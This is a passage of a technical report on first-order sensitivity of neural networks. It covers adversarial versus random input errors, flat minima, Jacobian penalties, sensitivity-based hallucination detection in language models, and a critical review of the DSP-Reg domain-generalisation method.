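Random errors rarely point in the direction that changes the output most. Let g be the gradient of a single output with respect to d inputs. A random perturbation of length ℓ, with all directions equally likely, changes the output by an amount with standard deviation ‖g‖ℓ/√d. A perturbation of the same length along g changes it by ‖g‖ℓ, which is √d times as much. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so √d is about 388.

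Suppose that each input of such an image has independent noise of standard deviation σ, and that the margin is ten times the standard deviation this noise produces in the gap. The noise has a typical length of 388σ, but the probability that it flips the decision is Φ(−10), less than one in 10²². To first order, a perturbation in the direction that reduces the gap fastest can flip the decision with a length of 10σ, which is 2.6 per cent of the noise's typical length.

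The same s describes both random and adversarial input errors. Among all input errors with δxᵀΣ_x⁻¹δx ≤ r², the largest first-order change in the output is r times s, where s includes input errors only. A random draw has r ≈ √d, but nearly all of it lies in directions that don't change the output to first order. An attacker can choose an error with a much smaller r that lies entirely in the direction that changes the output most.

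For low-precision arithmetic, Sakr and colleagues also derived a precision that guarantees that points outside the classifier's margin band stay on the same side of the decision boundary, even under the worst possible rounding. With N inputs, this guarantee allows for an input-rounding effect of up to √(3N) times its standard deviation. For 30 inputs that is a factor of 9.5, which requires about three extra bits.

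Simulations with random noise also measure the average case, even if they report a high percentile. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) estimate the 95th percentile of a network's mean squared error over noise draws and plot it against noise size. The covariance law predicts the start of such a curve, because for small noise the mean squared error should rise by about the average trace of J_xΣ_xJ_xᵀ. Neither the curve nor the law covers deliberately chosen perturbations.

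A small gradient does not rule out an attack either. In the single-unit network from the beginning of this report, J_x is zero at x = 0.4, but raising x past 0.5 turns the unit on and changes the output.

### From weight stability to input stability

Many researchers expect a network to be robust to input changes if its trained weights are at a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely change the training loss. This idea has a mathematical basis because the first layer multiplies weights by inputs.

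Let G₁ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to z₁ = W₁x + b₁. As shown earlier, J_x = G₁W₁, and the derivative with respect to a first-layer weight is an entry of G₁ times an entry of x. Write J_W₁ for the part of J_θ that belongs to W₁. Its squared entries add up to ‖G₁‖²‖x‖², so ‖J_W₁‖ = ‖G₁‖‖x‖. Multiplying G₁ by W₁ lengthens it by at most ‖W₁‖, the largest factor by which W₁ stretches any vector. Therefore

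‖J_x‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) × ‖J_W₁‖

In the running example, ‖W₁‖ = √2, ‖x‖ = √5 and ‖J_W₁‖ = √20. The bound is √8, which equals the length of J_x = (2, 2).

If the network fits its training data perfectly and the loss is half the mean squared error, the trace of the loss's Hessian, a measure of its curvature, equals the average of ‖J_θ‖² over the training inputs. Because ‖J_θ‖² includes ‖J_W₁‖², a flat minimum with moderate first-layer weights must have small input gradients at the training points.

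Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, connect this smoothness to training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, estimates each step from a small batch of data, and the resulting noise pushes it out of minima where a small displacement grows from step to step. SGD is less able to stay in a sharp minimum than gradient descent on the full dataset, so it tends to settle in flat ones.

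The link is real but limited:

- It works in one direction. Two hidden units with equal input weights and opposite output weights cancel, so J_x is zero while J_W₁ is not.
- It needs ‖W₁‖. In a ReLU network, dividing W₁ and b₁ by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged but makes J_W₁ ten times larger. Flatness alone is therefore not a measure of input stability.
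- It holds at the training inputs. The gradients may be larger elsewhere.
- With the usual classification loss, very confident predictions flatten the loss even if the scores are sensitive.

Yoo and Yoon (2025) argue in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* for a link in both directions between input changes and weight changes. For each weight change δθ, they solve J_θ δθ = J_x δx to find an input change δx with the same effect on the output. The input change is at most σ_max/σ_min times as long as the weight change, where σ_max is the largest singular value of J_θ (the most it can stretch a vector) and σ_min is the smallest singular value of J_x.

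This argument uses the first-order model and requires both Jacobians to have full rank. Yoo and Yoon justify the second requirement with Sard's theorem, but the theorem concerns the output values at which the rank drops, not the inputs. A ReLU network can still have J_x = 0 over a whole region of inputs, as the single-unit network does for every x below 0.5. If the outputs are probabilities, they add up to 1, so the rank is never full. When σ_min is close to zero, the factor is so large that the result is of little use.

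They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with several ways of altering the training images. Lower is better throughout the table. The first attack limits the total length of the perturbation, and the second limits the change to each pixel.

| Training images | Sharpness, PAC-Bayes measure | Sharpness, low-pass measure | Sharpness, local measure | Error on corrupted images | Error, length-limited attack | Error, pixel-limited attack |
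|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 166.7 | 1.01 | 10.3 | 30.5% | 77.7% | 98.5% |
| AugMix | 116.7 | 0.52 | 7.4 | 15.2% | 70.7% | 99.6% |
| PixMix | 105.3 | 0.37 | 9.2 | 10.6% | 65.2% | 99.5% |
| DeepAug | 66.9 | 0.71 | 11.1 | 31.9% | 91.1% | 100.0% |

AugMix and PixMix gave flatter minima and far fewer errors on corrupted images, but their networks misclassified almost every image under the pixel-limited attack. DeepAug had the flattest minimum by one measure but did worse than ordinary training on all three tests. Training on altered images can make a network robust directly, with flatness as a side effect, so even the favourable results don't show that flatness caused the robustness.

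A particle-physics experiment has the same difficulty. In *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, Glowacki (2026) penalised a classifier for giving different answers before and after a change of reference frame. With the penalty, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian was 8 per cent of its value without it, and the classifier was less sensitive to noise in the measured momenta. But the experiment compared only one network of each kind, and the penalty itself trains the network to ignore certain input changes.

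### Training for a smaller input Jacobian

A more direct approach is to penalise the input Jacobian during training. *Teaching the Teacher* (2025) uses the standard form,

loss + λ × E‖J_x‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the average runs over training inputs. If the input errors are independent with variance σ², the trace of J_xΣ_xJ_xᵀ is σ²‖J_x‖², so the penalty is proportional to the trace of the law's input term. Choosing a different Σ_x gives a targeted penalty. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) puts most of the weight on a few directions in the network's internal representation, those that carry misleading cues.

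Adding noise to the training inputs has a similar effect. For a single output f and a target t, noise of variance σ² turns the squared error into approximately

(f − t)² + σ²‖J_x‖² + σ²(f − t) × tr(H_x)

where H_x is the matrix of second derivatives of f with respect to the inputs. The last term disappears if the network fits the data well, or if it is a ReLU network whose units stay on the same side of their kinks. This is why *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) describes noise and gradient penalties as equivalent only under certain conditions. The paper also analyses a penalty on derivatives with respect to the inner weights, which corresponds to part of the law's parameter term.

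Computing J_x at every training step takes a lot of computation for networks with many outputs. *DREG* (2026) instead penalises the squared entries of each layer's own Jacobian, DᵢWᵢ, since the forward pass already computes most of what this requires. The product of the norms of these layer Jacobians is an upper bound on ‖J_x‖, but it does not account for how the layers' Jacobians align. The penalty may therefore suppress directions that later layers would have removed.

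*Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) penalises either the Jacobian or the weights of networks whose internal state evolves continuously, so that nearby states converge. On two sets of small greyscale images, this improved average test accuracy by up to 34 per cent under input noise and up to 30 per cent under attack. The two plausibly improve together because ‖g‖ multiplies the effect of random and chosen perturbations alike.

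*RobustVLA* (2025) applies the idea to robots that act on camera images and instructions. It penalises the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action with respect to the observation, and caps the penalty so that a few extreme gradients can't dominate training.

A smaller Jacobian does not always mean more stable decisions. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by 10 divides ‖J_x‖ by 10, but it also divides m and s by 10, so Φ(−m/s) does not change. Comparing m/s before and after applying a penalty shows whether the penalty has worked.

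### Sensitivity and errors in language models

Two papers from 2026 use first-order sensitivity to judge the answers of language models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose the Token Constraint Bound, which divides a tolerance by the size of a Jacobian:

tolerance / ‖J_h‖

J_h is the matrix of derivatives of the next-token probabilities with respect to h, the model's last internal vector. (A token is a word or part of a word.) For independent errors of equal variance in h, ‖J_h‖² is proportional to the trace of the covariance matrix of the probabilities. A large bound is supposed to mean that h can change a lot before another token becomes the most probable.

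When prompts were chosen for a high value of the bound as well as for accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered correctly 72 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent in the worst case when the wording changed slightly. When prompts were chosen by the probability of the correct answer, the figures were 70 and 40 per cent.

However, the bound is seriously flawed as a measure of decision stability, because probabilities barely change when the model is very confident. Suppose two tokens have scores that differ by 11.3, and let D be the distance between their output weight vectors. With the paper's tolerance of 1, the bound is about 57,000/D. But a change in h of length 11.3/D is enough to make the scores equal, so the bound is too large by a factor of about 5,000. The bound also rises when probability is spread thinly over many tokens. Across 309 varied prompts, it had a correlation of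 −0.40 with the gap between the top two scores. Dividing that gap by its standard deviation, as in m/s, avoids both problems.

Even a correct measure of stability would not measure whether the output is true. For one arithmetic problem, Liu and colleagues found a prompt that gave a bound of more than 49,000 and an accuracy of zero.

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, try to detect exactly such errors, which a model repeats with confidence. Output variance can't help here, since the output is equally stable for a known fact and for an entrenched mistake. Their method looks at derivatives with respect to the weights instead:

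1. Let the model answer, and pick out the name or other entity in the answer.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on that entity with respect to the weights of the last block of layers, treating the answer as correct.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the vectors that represent the question, and compute the gradient again.
4. Multiply the length of the first gradient by 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two.

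A high score indicates a likely error. The results use the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, so random guessing gives 0.5. On the TriviaQA question set, the method reached 0.81 with Llama-3-8B, while EigenScore, which examines the model's internal vectors, reached 0.72. The method performed best in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

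The harder test keeps only questions the model answered consistently in five attempts. The score for TriviaQA fell to 0.72, compared with 0.69 for the best alternative. The advantage was larger on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset (0.78 against 0.66), and almost zero on Natural Questions, a set of search queries (0.766 against 0.761).

The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Liew and colleagues use a first-order argument to replace noise in the question with a change in the last block's weights, then show that the new gradient is large where the loss is sharply curved. The proof assumes that the first gradient is zero, but the score has that gradient's length as a factor, so the score would then be zero for facts and errors alike. The measured correlation of 0.86 between the score and the curvature supports the method better than the proof does.

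The noise level also matters more than the paper suggests. The paper reports fluctuations of less than 2 per cent, but its figures for Llama-2-7B on SQuAD range from 0.69 to 0.80. The method may also flag correct answers about rare facts, because a model may memorise these facts in the same fragile way as its mistakes.

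## Attributing output variance to single parameters

The parameter term of the covariance law combines the effects of all parameter errors. An engineer who can give extra bits to only some weights also needs to know which weights contribute most to the output variance.

### The share of each parameter

Let j_k be the column of J_θ that contains the derivatives of all outputs with respect to the parameter θ_k. If the parameter errors are uncorrelated, Σ_θ is diagonal and the parameter term becomes a sum with one matrix per parameter:

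J_θ Σ_θ J_θᵀ = Σₖ Var(θ_k) j_k j_kᵀ

Taking the trace gives each parameter a single contribution to the output variance, Var(θ_k)‖j_k‖². In the running example, the four active parameters w₁₁, w₁₂, b₁ and v₁ have derivatives of 2, 4, 2 and 2 and a variance of 0.0025 each. They contribute 0.01, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, so w₁₂ accounts for 57 per cent of the parameter term's total of 0.07. Storing w₁₂ with one more bit would halve its rounding error and reduce that total by 0.03. Adding the bit to b₁ instead would reduce it by only 0.0075.

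These shares apply to one input. Han and colleagues average them over the data to define the sensitivity index

s_k = Var(θ_k) E[‖j_k(x)‖²]

Averaging over the data can change the ranking. At x = (2, 1), both hidden units of the example network are on, and w₂₁ has a derivative of 6. If the data consist of this input and the original one in equal numbers, w₂₁ has the largest index, 0.045 out of a total of 0.139, although it had no effect at the original input.

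### Correlated parameter errors

If the parameter errors are correlated, the trace gains a term for every pair of parameters:

2 Cov(θ_k, θ_l) j_kᵀj_l

This term depends on both parameters, and there is no unique way to divide it between them. Suppose the errors in w₁₂ and b₁ have a correlation of −0.8. Their pair term is then 2 × (−0.002) × 4 × 2 = −0.032, which lowers the total variance from 0.07 to 0.038. Giving half of the term to each parameter leaves b₁ with 0.01 − 0.016 = −0.006, which is hard to interpret as a share of a variance.

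*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) studies a way to divide the output variance that comes from cooperative game theory. The method reveals the errors one at a time, records how much of the variance each new error explains, and averages over all possible orders. The Shapley effects are never negative and add up to the total variance. In the example, they are 0.0144 for w₁₂ and 0.0036 for b₁, while w₁₁ and v₁ keep 0.01 each. An exact calculation for a general network has to consider every subset of the parameters, and the 183-parameter network has about 10⁵⁵ subsets, so large networks need random sampling of the orders or a simpler structure.

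Han and colleagues acknowledge the problem and bound the error in each share by the sum of |Cov(θ_k, θ_l)| |j_kᵀj_l| over all other parameters. For b₁ this bound is 0.016, which is more than the share itself. In a network with 25 million equally influential parameters and one output, an average correlation of 0.00000004 makes the bound as large as the share. The actual error may be much smaller because positive and negative terms can cancel, but the bound doesn't guarantee that.

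Errors left over from training are often strongly correlated, because one weight can make up for another. In the network y = w₁w₂x from the discussion of linearised Laplace, each weight has a variance of about 0.5 and their covariance is about −0.5. The diagonal shares, which ignore the covariance, add up to 1, while the full parameter term, which includes it, is 0.0001. Rounding errors come closer to satisfying the diagonal assumption that errors in different weights are uncorrelated.

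### The link to Fisher information

Fisher information measures how much data reveal about a parameter. For a model that assigns the label y a probability p(y | x, θ) given the input x, the score u_k is the derivative of log p(y | x, θ) with respect to θ_k. The diagonal entry I_kk of the Fisher information matrix is the average of u_k² over inputs from the data and labels drawn from p(y | x, θ).

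Han and colleagues state that s_k = Var(θ_k) I_kk. For one output f with Gaussian noise of variance v, the score is

u_k = (y − f)/v × ∂f/∂θ_k

The average of (y − f)² is v, so I_kk = E[(∂f/∂θ_k)²]/v and

s_k = v Var(θ_k) I_kk

The two sides of the published equation are therefore proportional, and equal only if v = 1. Their units also differ. If the output is in metres, s_k is in square metres, but Var(θ_k) I_kk has no units. The paper derives a proportionality and then drops the constant.

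The derivation factors the score into a scalar, the same for every parameter, times the derivative of the output. This works for one output. A classifier with several classes has a vector of derivatives for each parameter, and its softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that depend on one another. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, derive the Fisher information for this case. Its diagonal entries, averaged over inputs, are

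I_kk = E[j_kᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) j_k]

where the matrix in brackets, built from the predicted probabilities p, is the one that Tarawneh uses to weight score errors. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) gives the general form, in which the matrix in the middle is the Fisher information of the outputs themselves.

That matrix can change how parameters compare. Suppose a classifier gives two classes a probability of one half each. One parameter raises both scores equally, so j_k = (1, 1), and another raises one and lowers the other, so j_k = (1, −1). If the parameters have equal variances, they have the same s_k. But the Fisher information is 0 for the first parameter, because raising both scores equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, and 1 for the second.

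Even in a two-class model with a single output, the factor p(1 − p) varies between inputs, from 0.25 for an even split to 0.01 for a prediction with 99 per cent confidence. Two parameters can therefore have the same s_k but very different Fisher information if one affects the output for ambiguous images and the other for clear ones. Han and colleagues neglect this variation.

The variance Var(θ_k) deserves as much attention as the Fisher information it multiplies. If the parameter errors come from limited data, a diagonal Laplace approximation with N training examples gives Var(θ_k) = 1/(τ + N I_kk). For a Gaussian output,

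s_k = v I_kk / (τ + N I_kk)

which is close to v/N for every parameter that the data determine well. A parameter with a large effect on the output is also one that the data pin down tightly, and the two facts cancel. With N = 1,000 and τ = 1, parameters with a Fisher information of 1 and 100 have indices within 0.1 per cent of each other. Setting both variances to 1 makes one index a hundred times the other.

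### Training with DSP-Reg

Han and colleagues apply the index to domain generalisation, which means training a model on several kinds of data so that it also works on a kind it has not encountered. For example, a classifier might learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons and then have to recognise sketches. Their idea is that a parameter whose sensitivity differs between the training domains has probably learned something specific to one of them. DSP-Reg, short for domain-sensitive parameter regularisation, has three steps:

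1. Compute the index s_k separately for each training domain.
2. Divide the standard deviation of these values by their mean, plus a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero. The result is the coefficient of variation c_k.
3. Train on the loss L + λ Σₖ c_k (∂L/∂θ_k)².

The coefficients start at 1, and training recomputes them every two epochs. The penalty strength λ is 0.001.

To illustrate what c_k measures in the running example, suppose every image in domain A is the input (1, 2), every image in domain B is the input (2, 1), and all variances are 1.

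| Parameter | s_k in domain A | s_k in domain B | Mean | c_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁₁ | 4 | 16 | 10 | 0.6 |
| w₁₂ | 16 | 4 | 10 | 0.6 |
| b₁ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| w₂₁ | 0 | 36 | 18 | 1 |
| w₂₂ | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 1 |
| b₂ | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 1 |
| v₁ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| v₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The coefficient c_k measures relative change, so v₂ has a larger c_k than w₁₂ even though its index changes by only 1 and that of w₁₂ by 12. The paper's appendix equates ranking by c_k with ranking by how much E‖j_k‖² changes across domains, which is true only if the change is measured relative to the mean.

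The method departs from the covariance theory in two ways. First, it uses unit variances. This doesn't distort c_k, because any variance that is the same in all domains cancels in the ratio (apart from ε). But for the same reason, c_k doesn't depend on the size of the parameter errors, which the covariance law needs.

The other, more important departure is that the program uses derivatives of the loss instead of the output, and these also depend on how wrong the prediction is. For a single output with squared-error loss, the squared loss gradient is the squared output derivative times the squared residual (the prediction minus the target). Suppose the output derivatives are the same in two domains, but the residuals are 0.1 in one and 0.2 in the other. Every parameter then has a c_k of 0.6, only because the network fits one domain less well. Kunstner and colleagues also point out that squared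 loss gradients go to zero as the fit becomes perfect, while the Fisher information does not.

Estimating ‖j_k‖² for every parameter takes about as much computation as a loss gradient, so speed is not a good reason for the substitution. If u is a vector of random signs, one for each output, the average of (uᵀj_k)² is exactly ‖j_k‖², so one backward sweep per image with a random u gives an unbiased estimate for every parameter at once.

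Both versions need a separate gradient for each image, because the mean of the squared gradients can't be computed from the mean gradient. For example, two images with gradients of 1 and −1 have a mean squared gradient of 1 but a mean gradient of 0. The formula in Han and colleagues averages squares over images, but the paper also recommends a single backward pass per batch, which in standard libraries returns only the combined gradient. *Fishr* (2021), an earlier method that matches gradient variances across domains, uses only the classifier layer because storing individual gradients for the rest of a ResNet-50 took too much memory.

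van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, measured how much such choices matter in a related method, Elastic Weight Consolidation. That method uses the diagonal Fisher information to protect weights that are important for earlier tasks. On small photographs split into five tasks, the exact calculation led to an accuracy of 84.9 per cent, and squaring the gradients of whole batches led to 83.4 per cent. The gap is about 1.6 standard errors, so it is suggestive at best. On handwritten digits the best accuracies were nearly equal, but the batch version needed a penalty strength orders of magnitude larger.

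### What the penalty does

At a minimum of the full training loss, the average gradient is zero, so a penalty calculated from the whole dataset would be zero too. DSP-Reg uses small batches, whose gradients scatter around zero. If each batch has n independently drawn images and all domains are equally common, the average penalty at such a minimum is

(λ/n) Σₖ c_k s̄_k

where s̄_k is the squared loss gradient of a single image, averaged over all domains. The penalty therefore steers training towards weights at which individual images have small loss gradients, especially for parameters with a large c_k. It doesn't directly equalise the domains, because c_k stays fixed between updates, and shrinking the index by the same factor in every domain would leave c_k unchanged anyway.

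Han and colleagues report that the penalty barely slows training, from 2.9 to 2.8 iterations per second. This is surprising because computing the penalty's gradient requires differentiating the loss gradient, which usually takes at least as long as computing the loss gradient itself. If the program treats the loss gradient as a constant, the penalty's gradient is zero and the penalty doesn't affect the weights.

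### Rescaling a ReLU unit

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α does not change the network's function. This rescaling divides the derivatives with respect to the incoming parameters by α and multiplies those with respect to the outgoing weights by α. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used the symmetry in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to show that a minimum can be made arbitrarily sharp without changing any prediction.

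With fixed variances, s_k changes by the square of these factors. Rescaling the first unit of the running example with α = 10 changes its derivatives at the original input from 2, 4, 2 and 2 to 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 20. The share of w₁₂ in the parameter term falls from 57 to 0.04 per cent, and v₁ accounts for almost all of the term.

The contradiction disappears if the variances are rescaled along with the weights. An error of 5 per cent in each weight scales with that weight, so rescaling does not change s_k. An absolute error of 0.05 in each stored weight has a different effect in the two versions of the network, so s_k should differ. Unit variances describe neither case, so a ranking of parameters by s_k with unit variances partly reflects an arbitrary choice of scale.

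Rescaling doesn't change the coefficient c_k, because it multiplies a parameter's index by the same factor in every domain. This is an advantage over s_k. Rescaling can still change the penalty, which multiplies c_k by a squared loss gradient that does change. If all the coefficients were 1, rescaling the example's first unit with α ≈ 1.6 would cut the penalty at the original input by 30 per cent without changing any predictions.

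### Whether unequal sensitivity marks a domain-specific parameter

Han and colleagues offer a proof that a parameter is domain-specific if its c_k is non-zero. They say a parameter depends only on domain-invariant statistics if its derivative can be written as j_k(x) = g(T(x)), where the statistic T(x) has the same mean square in every domain. Their lemma states that s_k is then the same in every domain. If the lemma holds, unequal values of s_k would rule out such a dependence.

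The lemma is false, because equal averages of ‖T‖² do not imply equal averages of ‖g(T)‖². For example, the model y = θx² with T(x) = x has g(T) = T². In domain A, x is 1 or −1 with equal probability. In domain B, x is 0 three quarters of the time, and otherwise 2 or −2 with equal probability. The mean of T² is 1 in both domains, but s_k depends on the mean of T⁴, which is 1 in domain A and 4 in domain B, so c_k is 0.6.

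The definition is also too weak to exclude anything. T can map every input to a different point on a sphere of radius 1. The mean square of T is then 1 in every domain, and since T(x) identifies the input x, every derivative is a function of T. By this definition, all parameters depend only on domain-invariant statistics.

The lemma holds if T(x) has the same distribution in every domain, not just the same mean square. Any function of T then has the same distribution in every domain, so s_k is constant. The corrected lemma supports a much weaker conclusion than the paper draws. A non-zero c_k shows only that the distribution of the derivative differs between domains, which can happen for harmless reasons. Suppose the correct output is twice the input in every domain, and a network y = wx has learned w = 2. If the inputs in one domain are twice as large as in the other, the values of s_k differ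 by a factor of four and c_k is again 0.6, although the weight is correct in both.

A parameter with c_k = 0 is not necessarily safe either. Suppose x is 1 or −1 depending on an image's background, and the background indicates one class in domain A and the opposite class in domain B. The squared derivative of the output with respect to the weight on x is always 1, so c_k is zero even though the weight makes the output depend on a misleading cue. Loss gradients can reveal the problem because they depend on the labels, so in this case the program's departure from the theory improves the method. If the targets are x in domain A and −x in domain B, a weight of 0.5 has squared gradients of 0.25 and 2.25 under half the squared error, and c_k is 0.8.

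Sampling error also adds to c_k. With three identical domains, 32 images from each and Gaussian gradients, it alone typically produces a c_k of about 0.2.

### The experiments

Han and colleagues tested DSP-Reg with ResNet-50 on five image datasets. They trained on all domains but one, measured accuracy on the remaining domain, and repeated this for each domain with three random seeds. Of the other methods they compared, the best two were GMDG and GGA (from *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization*, 2025).

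Two methods outside that comparison did slightly better on the same five collections. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averages the weights from many training steps to find a flat minimum. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) introduces GENIE, which rescales each parameter's update according to how consistent its gradients are. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

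| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| GMDG | 85.6 | 79.2 | 70.7 | 51.1 | 44.6 | 66.3 |
| GGA | 87.3 | 79.9 | 68.5 | 50.6 | 45.2 | 66.3 |
| DSP-Reg | 87.5 | 80.1 | 69.4 | 50.7 | 45.6 | 66.7 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| GENIE | 87.8 | 80.7 | 69.7 | 52.0 | 44.1 | 66.9 |

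DSP-Reg's lead over GGA is about 1.5 standard errors, if the reported uncertainties are standard errors and the results are independent. Published results for the same method can differ by more than this lead. The paper's main table reports 85.5 per cent on PACS and 40.9 per cent on DomainNet for plain training, but its appendix reports 84.2 and 43.8 per cent. Using the appendix figure would shrink the gain over plain training on DomainNet from 4.7 to 1.8 points.

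The most informative results come from removing parts of the method on PACS:

| Version | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| Full method | 87.5% |
| No penalty (λ = 0) | 85.5% |
| Uniform weights (c_k = 1) | 85.8% |
| c_k computed only once, at the start | 85.7% |

A plain gradient penalty appears to add 0.3 points, and the weights c_k another 1.7. This is the best evidence that c_k carries useful information, but the comparison kept λ fixed. Replacing coefficients that are mostly below 1 with 1 makes the penalty stronger, so the two versions also differed in penalty strength. A fairer test would tune λ separately for each version, or shuffle the coefficients among the parameters, which would keep their sizes but break their link to particular parameters. The 85.5 per cent reported without a penalty matches the DomainBed benchmark's published figure for plain training, so it may not come from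 a new run.

Han and colleagues also plot c_k for 2,500 parameters of one layer and find that most values fall during training. They don't show the same plot for training without the penalty, so it isn't clear that the penalty caused the fall.

Even if the gains are real, they provide very little evidence about the covariance theory, because DSP-Reg's calculations use neither input errors nor the actual sizes of parameter errors, and SWAD achieves a similar average accuracy without a sensitivity index. A direct test of s_k would add errors of known size to one parameter at a time and compare the resulting output variance with the prediction. To test whether c_k identifies domain-specific parameters, one could reset the parameters with the largest coefficients to their values before training on the domains and check whether accuracy falls mainly in one domain. Resetting an equal number of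 randomly chosen parameters in the same layers would serve as a control.
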